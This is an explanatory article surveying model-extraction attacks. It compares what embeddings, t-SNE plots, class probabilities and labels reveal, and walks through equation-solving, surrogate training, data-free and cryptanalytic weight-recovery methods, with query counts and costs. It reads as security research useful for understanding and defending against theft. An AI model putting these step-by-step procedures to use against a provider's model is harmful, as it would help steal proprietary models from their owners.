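# Which outputs let an adversary copy a model: embeddings, t-SNE projections and class probabilities

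## What a model can return, and how a copy is judged

Model extraction, often called model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. For example, a company trains a classifier and charges for predictions through an online interface. A customer sends inputs, keeps the responses and trains a second model to reproduce them. The customer pays only for the queries, but the original model took data, expert labour and computing time to build. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than a hundred papers on such attacks and the defences against them, most published in 2016 or later.

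Some model interfaces return only the name of a class, and many also return probabilities. Others return a long vector from deep inside the model, or a point on a plot. All of these outputs come from the same computation, so the easiest way to compare them is to follow one input through it.

### From features to a label

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. A photograph enters as features, a list of numbers that here are pixel values. The encoder, which is every layer except the last, turns the features into an embedding *h*: a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers that places the photograph near others the model treats as similar. The head then turns the embedding into one raw score per class. In the simplest case the head is a single linear layer, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, and the scores *z* are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

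$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where *K* is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. That list is the posterior. The hard label is the class with the largest entry, "cat".

Each step loses information. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change the posterior, so a posterior determines the logits only up to a common additive constant. Doubling the logits changes the posterior (the probability of "cat" rises from 0.67 to 0.87) but not the label, so a customer who receives only the label cannot tell a confident "cat" from a marginal one.

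The t-SNE projection is made from the embeddings of a batch of inputs and doesn't use the head. The t-SNE algorithm arranges the embeddings as points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. OpenAI's *Visualizing the embeddings in 2D*, an archived recipe, uses it to reduce the embeddings of food reviews from 1,536 numbers each to two. The two coordinates mean little by themselves, because the same review would probably land somewhere else in a different batch.

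### What the adversary has, and what counts as success

The model under attack is the target model, and the copy is the surrogate. Other authors call the target the "victim" or "oracle" and the surrogate the "substitute", "clone" or "knockoff". An adversary with black-box access can learn about the target only from its responses. An adversary with white-box access also knows the target's architecture and parameters, so there is little left to copy.

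The query budget is the number of queries the adversary can make. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, attribute it to rate limits and cost. The cost can be small. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google then charged at least $0.50 per thousand queries, so 100,000 queries could cost as little as $50.

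"Black box" describes the adversary's access to the target model, so black-box attacks can still differ in what data and knowledge the adversary starts with. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) separates data-based extraction, where the adversary has inputs resembling the target's training data, from data-free extraction, where the adversary has no real data and must generate the queries. Some attacks also assume that the adversary knows the target's architecture.

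Adversaries also have different goals. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that performs the task, without paying for the original. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a copy to study before attacking the target in another way, and the copy is useful only if it makes mistakes on the same inputs as the target. The adversary might then craft inputs that the target will misclassify, or work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

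The two aims call for different measures. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which surrogate and target give the same answer, right or wrong. Take ten photographs of cats and dogs, a target that gets numbers 9 and 10 wrong, and three surrogates:

| Model | Wrong on | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9, 10 | 80% | |
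| Surrogate A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate B | 7, 8 | 80% | 60% |
| Surrogate C | none | 100% | 80% |

A thief has no reason to prefer A to B. B is poor for reconnaissance, because it disagrees with the target on four photographs out of ten. C is the best classifier, better even than the target, but it is an imperfect replica.

Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. If the target's accuracy is *a* and the surrogate's is *b*, fidelity must lie between *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the test inputs, even if neither was copied from the other. So a fidelity of 90% is weak evidence of copying when the task is easy, but strong evidence when the target is often wrong.

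Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using the same random seeds as the target. The copies agreed with the target on 93.7% of the test pictures but on only 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. Because the seeds matched, the disagreement came from tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic. A copy made by training therefore cannot realistically be expected to reach 100% fidelity.

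A stricter standard is what Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, where the surrogate and target return the same output on every possible input. Recovering the identical weights would be stricter still, but queries cannot achieve this for the common kind of network whose units output zero for negative sums, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's output unchanged.

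### Which responses follow from which

An adversary can compute the posterior from the logits, and read the label off the posterior. Jagielski and colleagues list two kinds of output between the full posterior and the label alone: the top label with its score, and the top *k* labels with their scores. Many papers divide attacks into soft-label and hard-label ones, but "soft label" does not always mean the same thing. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* uses it for a full probability distribution, whereas *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses it for access to raw logits.

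An adversary who has the embedding and the classification head can compute the posterior in the same way. They can't recover the embedding from the posterior when the embedding has many more dimensions than there are classes, because many different embeddings then give the same three or four probabilities.

The t-SNE projection does not fit on this line. It can be computed from a batch of embeddings, but it does not determine the class probabilities. If all the embeddings are rotated together, the distances between them stay the same, so t-SNE can draw the same plot, but a classification head that has not been rotated with them will return different probabilities. The class probabilities do not determine the plot either, since two inputs with identical probabilities can have embeddings that lie far apart.

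Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, rank embeddings as the easiest response to exploit, followed by class probabilities and then t-SNE projections, which they describe as holding the least information. The ranking is a reasonable guess about difficulty, but counting the numbers in each response does not establish it. Two of their six datasets have only three classes, and three probabilities that must sum to one contain two free numbers, as many as a point on a plot.

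A general principle lies behind the parts of the ordering that do hold. Information theory measures what one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information *I*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. The data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, is that no function can raise this amount. Write *M* for the unknown target model and *R* for its responses to a fixed set of queries. Then for any processing *t*,

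$$I(t(R); M) \le I(R; M).$$

This holds only if *t* does not itself depend on the model. Softmax, picking the largest entry and t-SNE are all public procedures, so a posterior reveals no more about the target than the logits do, a label no more than the posterior, and a plot no more than the embeddings behind it. But the head is part of the target, so passing an embedding through it brings in the head's own weights, about which the embedding alone may reveal very little. An adversary who receives embeddings is closer to the encoder but still has to obtain a head.

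The inequality limits what an adversary with unlimited computing power could infer, but real adversaries train networks of limited size on limited data, so it doesn't rank the copies they can make. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. If the encryption key is public, a coded message contains as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader can't use it until someone decodes it. They therefore define usable information relative to the predictors an observer can run, and under that definition, processing data can increase its usable information. A plot on which the classes form separate clumps could in principle be easier to learn from than the long vectors used to make it.

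Much of what a richer response contains may also be irrelevant to the score. Accuracy and fidelity count labels, so detail that never changes a label doesn't directly raise either. Jagielski and colleagues copied a 1,000-class image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and found that it made almost no difference whether the interface returned all 1,000 probabilities or only the top five. They used a looser, top-five version of fidelity. For their larger surrogate and about 130,000 queries, it was 86.4% with all the probabilities and 86.7% with five; for 1.3 million queries, it was 96.2% and 95.9%.

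When a model's output really lacks information, an adversary can often make up for it with more queries. Tramèr and colleagues extracted several kinds of model from labels alone, with copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence values. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reconstructed the weights of small networks from hard labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The conditions favored the adversary, who knew the architecture and could submit any input, including ones that don't resemble real pictures.

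Occasionally, a less informative response produces a more accurate copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a test in which a surrogate trained on hard labels was slightly more accurate than one trained on probabilities. However, the query images were quite unlike the target's medical images, and both surrogates had less than half the target's accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about labels, but better evidence that the choice of queries can matter more than the response.

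### Models that read a network

The richest comparison of these responses concerns graph neural networks, or GNNs, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations. A GNN starts from each node's own features and repeatedly mixes in those of its neighbours. In one version of GraphSAGE, a widely used design that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced, layer *k* computes for node *v*

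$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\left(W^{k} \cdot \mathrm{mean}\left(\{h_v^{k-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

where *N*(*v*) is the set of *v*'s neighbours, *W*<sup>k</sup> is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. If a node has the value 2 and its two neighbours have 5 and 8, the mean is 5, and the layer applies its weights to that. After two layers a node's vector reflects neighbours of neighbours. The learned weights belong to no particular node, so the model can process nodes that were absent during training, or an entirely new graph. Hamilton and colleagues call this the inductive setting. In the transductive setting, a model learns from one fixed graph and predicts only for nodes already in it; new nodes require further training.

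Induction makes such a model practical to offer as a service, and also practical to copy. An adversary can submit their own nodes, each with its surrounding subgraph, and collect the responses. Shen and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on transductive GNNs assumed that the adversary's query graph had been part of the target's training, which few outsiders could arrange. Graphs also complicate the ordering slightly. In two of the three target designs that Shen and colleagues used, the final classifying layer also draws on neighbours, so a node's posterior depends on the embeddings of the nodes around it as well as its own.

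### Who returns what

Commercial classifiers have long returned more than a label. Tramèr and colleagues examined the main services in 2016 and found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all supplied high-precision confidence values; only PredictionIO did not. The practice continues in part. Google's video-labelling service gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1, according to Google Cloud's *google.cloud.videointelligence v1.types.LabelFrame*, and Google Cloud's documentation for its image service lists detected objects in descending order of confidence. Scores for only the labels a service returns give less information than a full posterior, and are closer to the intermediate grades on Jagielski and colleagues' list.

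Embedding services sell vectors. OpenAI's embeddings API, for example, returns a list of numbers that customers use for search or as input to their own models. Shen and colleagues mention several cases in which embeddings also cross networks, such as when a company splits a model between a user's device and the cloud.

Services that return only a projection are harder to find. Google's *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (2016) presented a tool for visualising vectors with t-SNE and other projection methods, and OpenAI's recipe runs t-SNE on embeddings that the customer has already received. In both cases the person viewing the plot normally has the vectors behind it and would have no reason to copy a model from the plot. The projection matters as a separate response only when a remote service returns the plot but withholds the embeddings, as in the graph-visualisation case that Shen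 and colleagues consider.

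## Class probabilities: from solving equations to training on soft labels

When a classifier returns probabilities, each response gives an equation in the classifier's unknown weights. For simple models, an adversary can solve these equations for the weights. For deep networks this is usually impractical, so the adversary trains a surrogate whose probabilities come close to the target's.

### Solving for the weights

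The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class classifier that multiplies each of *d* features by a weight, adds a bias *b* and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The other class gets the remaining probability, 1 − *p*. Dividing *p* by 1 − *p* cancels the denominators, and taking the logarithm of the result gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

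The left-hand side is the log-odds, which the adversary can compute from the response. The right-hand side is linear in the *d* weights and the bias, so *d* + 1 queries give *d* + 1 linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. These have a single solution unless the adversary chooses the queries badly, for example by placing all three on one line when there are two features.

Take a target with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. The adversary sends three queries:

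| Query | True log-odds | Probability to three decimals | Its log-odds | Probability to two decimals | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.498 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.924 | 2.498 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.498 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

At (0, 0) both features are zero, so the log-odds equal the bias. At (1, 0) they equal the bias plus the first weight, and at (0, 1) they equal the bias plus the second. The adversary recovers weights of 2.000 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498 from probabilities rounded to three decimals. Unrounded probabilities would give the exact values.

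Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on several public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. The attack needs more queries when the model has more features, but not when it was trained on more data.

The same algebra covers more than two classes. If a softmax sits directly on top of a linear layer, the log of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in the input:

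$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j).$$

An adversary can recover only the differences between classes, but these are enough to reproduce every posterior. Tramèr and colleagues fitted the weights numerically instead of using the ratios. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, their copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs after 265 queries and on all of them after 530. They also attacked a handwritten-digit recognition model that they had trained on Amazon's live service, which took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

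A hidden layer makes the equations harder to solve because the log-odds are no longer linear in the input, and a numerical solver can return weights that fit the responses imperfectly. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns. Their copy matched the target on 98.2% of test inputs with about one query for every two unknowns, and on 99.96% with five queries for every unknown.

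Decision trees need a different attack because their confidence values jump from one level to another. A tree sends each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which has its own label and confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used that pair to identify which leaf an input had reached. They then changed one feature at a time and noted where the leaf changed, which located the tests. They copied a 26-leaf tree exactly from the commercial service BigML, using 1,150 queries when some left features blank and 1,722 when all features were filled in.

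### Rounded probabilities and bare labels

An obvious precaution is to return fewer decimals. In the example, probabilities rounded to two decimals give the copy weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The copy's probabilities are slightly off, but the boundary between the classes only moves from *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 0.5 to *x*₂ = 1.994*x*₁ + 0.5. If both features range from −1 to 1, the two models assign different labels to about one point in 2,300.

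Rounding makes the log-odds less precise when the target's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. A probability rounded to two decimals as 0.62 could correspond to any log-odds between 0.47 and 0.51, while 0.99 could correspond to anything from 4.18 to 5.29. An adversary who can choose the queries will therefore prefer inputs near the decision boundary, where the two classes are about equally likely.

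In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, rounding class probabilities to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees, because different leaves then returned identical outputs.

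If the target returns only labels, the adversary has no equations to solve. The three queries in the example return positive, positive and negative, and many models fit those answers, including one with weights 0 and −1 and bias 0.5, which ignores the first feature. The adversary has to search for the boundary instead. The label flips at *x*₂ = 0.5 between (0, 0) and (0, 1), and at *x*₁ = −0.25 between (0, 0) and (−1, 0). Each query can halve the remaining interval, so ten queries locate one crossing to within a thousandth. The line through the two crossings is the target's boundary.

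That makes about 20 queries instead of three, and the result is less complete. Weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 produce the same boundary as the true values, so the adversary can reproduce every label but cannot recover the target's class probabilities.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a line-search attack of this kind, which Lowd and Meek had devised in 2005. It needed about 2,050 queries on average for two-class logistic regressions, roughly 50 times as many as solving equations. They needed fewer queries when they trained a surrogate, queried the points where it was least certain, and retrained it. The table shows averages over their data sets, and its first label-only figure is for this retraining method.

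| Target | Queries with probabilities | Agreement | Queries with labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

### Training on posteriors

Modern image classifiers have millions of weights, and the adversary often doesn't know their architecture. The standard attack, as *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes it, therefore trains the surrogate to match the target's class probabilities on an auxiliary set of inputs.

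Training needs a measure of how far the surrogate's posterior *q* is from the target's posterior *p*. The common choice is cross-entropy:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log q_k.$$

Some attacks instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of *p*. Since the entropy of *p* doesn't depend on the surrogate, both measures have the same gradient with respect to the surrogate's weights. With a hard label, *p* becomes a list with a 1 for the returned class and 0 everywhere else, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log *q* for that class.

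Training on posteriors and training on labels can produce different gradients, and so adjust the surrogate differently. For softmax outputs, the gradient with respect to the logits is *q* − *p*, where *q* is the surrogate's probabilities and *p* is the probabilities it is trained to match. Suppose the target gives a photograph probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, and the surrogate already gives the same. The gradient is zero if the surrogate is trained on these posteriors, so it doesn't change. Training it on the label "cat" instead gives a gradient of (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), which pushes its probability for cat towards 1 and away from the target's 0.67.

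The probabilities of the wrong classes therefore contain information that the label omits. They show that this cat looks more like a dog than a fox, and the ratio of 0.67 to 0.24 shows how far the photograph is from the boundary between cat and dog. When the target assigns almost all the probability to one class, the other probabilities are tiny and contribute little to the loss. One remedy comes from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues describe raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. At *T* = 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19.

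Soft targets also lower the variance of learning, which is how much the trained model depends on the particular sample it was trained on. The textbook argument concerns labels drawn at random. If 67% of human annotators would call a photograph a cat, a single annotator's label is a noisy estimate of that percentage. Averaging about 90 labels would bring the typical error down to five percentage points, while a posterior gives the percentage directly.

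That argument doesn't apply directly to a stolen label, because the target returns "cat" every time for the same input. The variance comes instead from the choice of queries. To match the labels, a surrogate only has to put each query on the correct side of the boundary. With few queries, many different boundaries do so, and a different set of queries could produce a quite different surrogate. Posteriors also fix each query's distance from the boundary, so fewer surrogates fit them. In the logistic example, only one surrogate fit the three posteriors, but a model that ignored half the input fit the three labels.

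Even with posteriors, training may not achieve high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem that, for deep random networks, methods relying on noisy averages over the data, such as gradient descent, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks are far from random, so the theorem is a reason for caution in general but doesn't establish that training will fail on a particular target.

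### How much the probabilities are worth

Knockoff Nets, an attack published by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz in 2019, applied this kind of training to complex image classifiers. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the adversary as not knowing the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The adversary queries the target with pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, and starts the surrogate from a pretrained network. The attack assumes the interface always returns the complete list of probabilities.

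A complete list isn't always necessary. In the 2020 experiments of Jagielski and colleagues on a 1,000-class target, the top five probabilities were worth about as much as all 1,000. The top label alone is a more drastic cut. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from March 2026, compares copies of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It covers two ways of choosing queries: Knockoff Nets, which uses existing pictures, and JBDA-TR, which makes synthetic queries by perturbing a stock of seed pictures. With ordinary training, the surrogates' accuracy was:

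| Response | Knockoff Nets queries | JBDA-TR queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 87.3% | 75.5% |
| Rounded probabilities | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Top label only | 83.5% | 62.6% |

Without the probabilities, the adversary lost under four percentage points with one set of queries and 13 with the other. A plausible reason for the larger loss is that slightly perturbed versions of a picture tend to get the same label but different probabilities, so the extra queries add little when only labels are returned. With rounded probabilities, the adversary lost at most about two points in either case.

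The training method matters as well. With Knockoff Nets queries and a variant known as the smoothing attack, surrogates reached 86.2% from labels and 87.9% from full probabilities. The gap had shrunk to less than two points. (Providers can also distort the probabilities deliberately, which is a separate matter from rounding them.)

In the same survey's medical-image test, surrogates trained on labels were slightly more accurate than those trained on probabilities. The target classified pictures of tissue with 85.7% accuracy, and the queries were everyday pictures and medical images of a different kind. In the survey's text, the surrogates' accuracy is 40.15% with labels and 37.06% with probabilities. In its table, the figures for what appears to be the same experiment are 36.32% and 34.69%, and the survey doesn't explain the difference.

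Both pairs favour labels, by 3.1 and 1.6 points, but the two figures for labels differ from each other by 3.8 points, more than either gap, so the experiment can't establish that labels were better. Probabilities could still lose their advantage on unfamiliar pictures if the target's responses to those pictures followed quirks that don't matter on real tissue images. A surrogate trained on probabilities would then learn to imitate these quirks, while one trained on labels would learn few of them.

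### Copying without any data

An adversary with no suitable pictures can generate them. In a typical data-free attack, a generator network turns random noise into inputs. The adversary trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs on those inputs, and trains the generator to produce inputs on which the two models' outputs differ. To improve the generator, the adversary needs to know how the target's output changes when the input changes slightly. They don't have the target's weights to compute this, so they estimate it by sending slightly altered inputs and comparing the probabilities.

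This can work well, but results vary widely. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists CIFAR-10 results under a heading for attacks that use probabilities. MAZE, a data-free attack that estimates changes in this way, produced a copy with 89.9% accuracy from a target with 92.3%. The ES Attack, also data-free, produced a copy with only 62.7% accuracy from a target with 91.9%. The two tests used different networks, so the figures don't isolate the quality of the attacks.

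The estimate fails when the target returns only labels, because a slight change to the input almost never changes the label. The adversary can instead calculate how the surrogate's outputs respond to any change, since they hold its weights. This is a poor guide to the target at first, but it improves as the surrogate comes to resemble the target.

### Recovering a deep network exactly

An adversary can still solve for the weights of some deep networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. The network is linear as long as no unit switches between these two states, so the input space divides into regions with a different linear function in each. The log-odds trick from logistic regression works within each region. The slope of the output changes abruptly at the edge of a region, where a unit switches, and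 the adversary can work out that unit's weights from the position of the edge.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) applied the idea to a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, using its raw logits. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that a recovery method common to this line of work failed beyond the third hidden layer. It introduced corrections that made it possible to recover considerably deeper networks end to end, but rounding errors remained the main obstacle.

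No method can do this efficiently for every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks require a number of queries exponential in their width, even when the adversary sees the logits. Such a network can output zero everywhere except in one tiny part of the input space, which the adversary has to find. If each feature can take 256 values, as in a typical digital image, a network 12 units wide can require on the order of four billion queries.

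An adversary who sees only labels can't measure the slopes directly, but can still find the boundary between classes. The boundary is flat within each region and usually bends where it crosses into another. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first attack that could in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy from labels alone. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), however, that attack's running time grew exponentially, and its experiments covered at most four hidden units.

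Carlini and colleagues found a faster way, which works as follows:

1. The adversary takes two random inputs with different labels and halves the distance between them repeatedly until they have a point on the boundary.
2. They move along the boundary until it bends, which means that some unit has switched.
3. They measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of the bend. Where the two flat pieces meet, they share a line (or its equivalent in higher dimensions), and that line lies in the plane on which the unit switches.
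4. A second bend from the same unit gives a second line. Together the two lines fix the plane, and so the unit's weights, except for their scale and sign.
5. The sign determines on which side of the plane the unit is active. On the active side its changes reach later layers, so the next bend caused by a later layer tends to come sooner. The adversary compares the distances at many points and takes a majority vote.
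6. With one layer recovered, they repeat the procedure on the next.

The unknown scale does no harm, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the steps on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours and finding the signs took another 8.5. This was a proof of concept rather than a complete black-box attack. At each layer, they assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. They calculated the direction of the boundary from the network's own formulas instead of measuring it with queries. The running times also exclude working out which bends belonged to the same unit, which would have taken weeks if done naively.

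The theory also had a gap. The attack depends on observing each unit switch, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found units in trained networks that were active for practically every input. Such a unit almost never causes a bend, yet its weights affect everything after it. The number of queries needed to observe one switching grew exponentially with the network's depth. They therefore leave the unit's weights unresolved at first and infer its effect from bends in the next layer.

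Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration using only black-box queries on a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. Ito and colleagues object that this network was artificial. Its weights were set at right angles to one another instead of learned from data, and its biases were adjusted so that each unit was active about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

Their own attack of September 2026 worked on trained networks. It finds the signs from measurements the adversary has already made, with no further queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, it got 506 of 510 signs right, while the older method got 337 with the same 50 bends per unit. Both methods had error-free information about the rest of the network, so the comparison tested only finding the signs.

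The complete attack recovered every unit in the smaller test networks except those that were almost never active, with errors in the normalised weights below one part in 100,000. It still requires a fully connected ReLU network that runs at high numerical precision, and it takes about 5.3 billion queries for a network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for one with six. At the minimum price Google charged in 2016, those queries would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million, respectively. The four-layer network classifies handwritten digits or clothing pictures and has about 13,500 parameters. Anyone with the public training data could train a comparable one in minutes.

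## Embeddings: copying the encoder itself

An adversary who receives embeddings can copy the encoder directly, and the encoder is often the more valuable part of a model because it can be reused. For example, the encoder in a model that separates cats from dogs can serve many other tasks that depend on what a photograph shows, while the head is only useful for the original task.

### What each response pins down

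Suppose the encoder is linear. It multiplies *d* input features by a matrix *W* to give an embedding of *k* numbers:

$$h = Wx$$

The adversary sends *d* inputs, none of them a linear combination of the others. Writing the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the responses as the columns of *H* gives *H* = *WX*, so the adversary can recover *W* exactly by computing *HX*<sup>−1</sup>. If the interface accepts any input, the adversary can avoid inverting *X* by setting a different feature to 1 in each query and the rest to 0, since each response is then a column of *W*.

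Now suppose the interface passes *h* through a linear head with *K* classes and returns only the posterior. As in the softmax attack in the previous section, the log of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in the input. Comparing every other class with the last one gives *K* − 1 ratios that determine all the others, so the adversary can learn only *K* − 1 linear functions of the input, however many queries they send. With three classes, the posteriors give 2 such functions, while an embedding of 256 numbers gives 256. If the inputs have 1,000 features, the adversary can recover 256,000 weights from embeddings but only 2,002 numbers from posteriors (1,000 weights and a constant for each function). Those 2,002 numbers are enough to predict every further response.

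For example, take an encoder that turns two features into (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, 3*x*₁ − *x*₂), and a two-class head whose log-odds are the first number minus the second. An adversary can work out all four encoder weights from two embeddings, but can learn from posteriors only that the log-odds are −2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂. An encoder that returned (−2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, 0) would produce the same posteriors, but it maps (0, 0) and (3, 2) to the same point, while the original maps them to different points.

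This loss doesn't affect an adversary who wants only the classifier, because the classifier uses no other directions, but it matters to one who wants the encoder for a different task.

Real encoders are nonlinear, so copying one takes far more than *d* queries. Each response gives the embedding of one input, and the surrogate has to generalise from those inputs to all others, so the adversary needs varied queries. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) plotted embeddings from several tasks and found that each task occupied its own small region of the embedding space. Someone copying the whole encoder therefore has to cover far more of the space than an ordinary customer does.

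For each input, a three-class posterior from a linear head still gives only two linear functions of the 256 numbers, but this no longer limits what all the responses together could reveal. The cryptanalytic attacks in the previous section recovered hidden weights from logits or even labels, though the label-only attacks needed billions of queries for tiny networks. The extra directions in an embedding are valuable because they spare the adversary that work.

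### Why a linear map does no harm

A useful copy doesn't need the same coordinates as the target. Suppose it returns *h*′ = *Ah*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. A customer of the target who scores inputs with weights *w* can get the same scores from the copy by using different weights:

$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w'\cdot h' = w\cdot h$$

Every linear classifier that works on the target's embeddings therefore has an equivalent on the copy's, and someone can train a new head without knowing *A*. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) uses this standard, counting two sets of representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map connects them.

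Similarity search is an exception, because an invertible linear map can change the angles between vectors. For example, it can send (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The only linear maps that preserve all angles are rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and combinations of these. The coordinates also matter to a customer who has stored millions of the target's vectors and wants to search them with the copy.

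With enough classes, posteriors can also determine the embedding up to a linear map. The proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) treats the same log-ratios, measured against one pivot class, as linear equations in the embedding. These can be solved if the number of independent equations equals the embedding's dimension. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), the condition is that the embeddings span the whole space, and so do the head's weight vectors after subtracting the pivot's. A 256-number embedding therefore needs at least 257 classes, far more than most classifiers have.

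### Direct extraction

The standard way to copy a nonlinear encoder is to train a surrogate on its embeddings. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) tried this on image encoders trained without labels. Among other training methods, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture (cropped or recoloured, for example) and dissimilar embeddings to different pictures.

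Their main attack, direct extraction, has a simple loop:

1. The adversary picks a picture and, optionally, makes two altered versions of it.
2. They send one version to the target and keep the embedding it returns.
3. They pass the other version through the surrogate.
4. A loss function measures how far the two embeddings differ.
5. The adversary adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch of pictures.

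The alterations turned out to be unnecessary. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried a more elaborate attack, which first reconstructed the small extra network that SimCLR attaches to the encoder during training and normally discards afterwards. This attack did much worse, with 59.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 76.9% for direct extraction.

These percentages come from linear evaluation, in which the tester freezes the encoder, trains a single linear layer on labelled pictures for some task, and measures accuracy on that task. In principle, a copy whose embeddings differ from the target's only by an invertible linear map gets the same score as the target. The labels used to train the linear layer come from the test's data, not from the target.

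### Matching vectors or telling them apart

The choice of loss made more difference than most other choices. Mean squared error treats each picture separately. If the target's embedding is *t* and the surrogate's is *s*, it is the average of the squared differences between their coordinates. Contrastive losses compare each embedding with those of other pictures as well. For a batch of *N* pictures, a simple form of the loss known as InfoNCE is

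$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates close rivals. The surrogate's embedding of picture *i* has to pick out the target's embedding of the same picture from all *N* in the batch. The soft nearest neighbour loss works in a similar way, but with distances between points.

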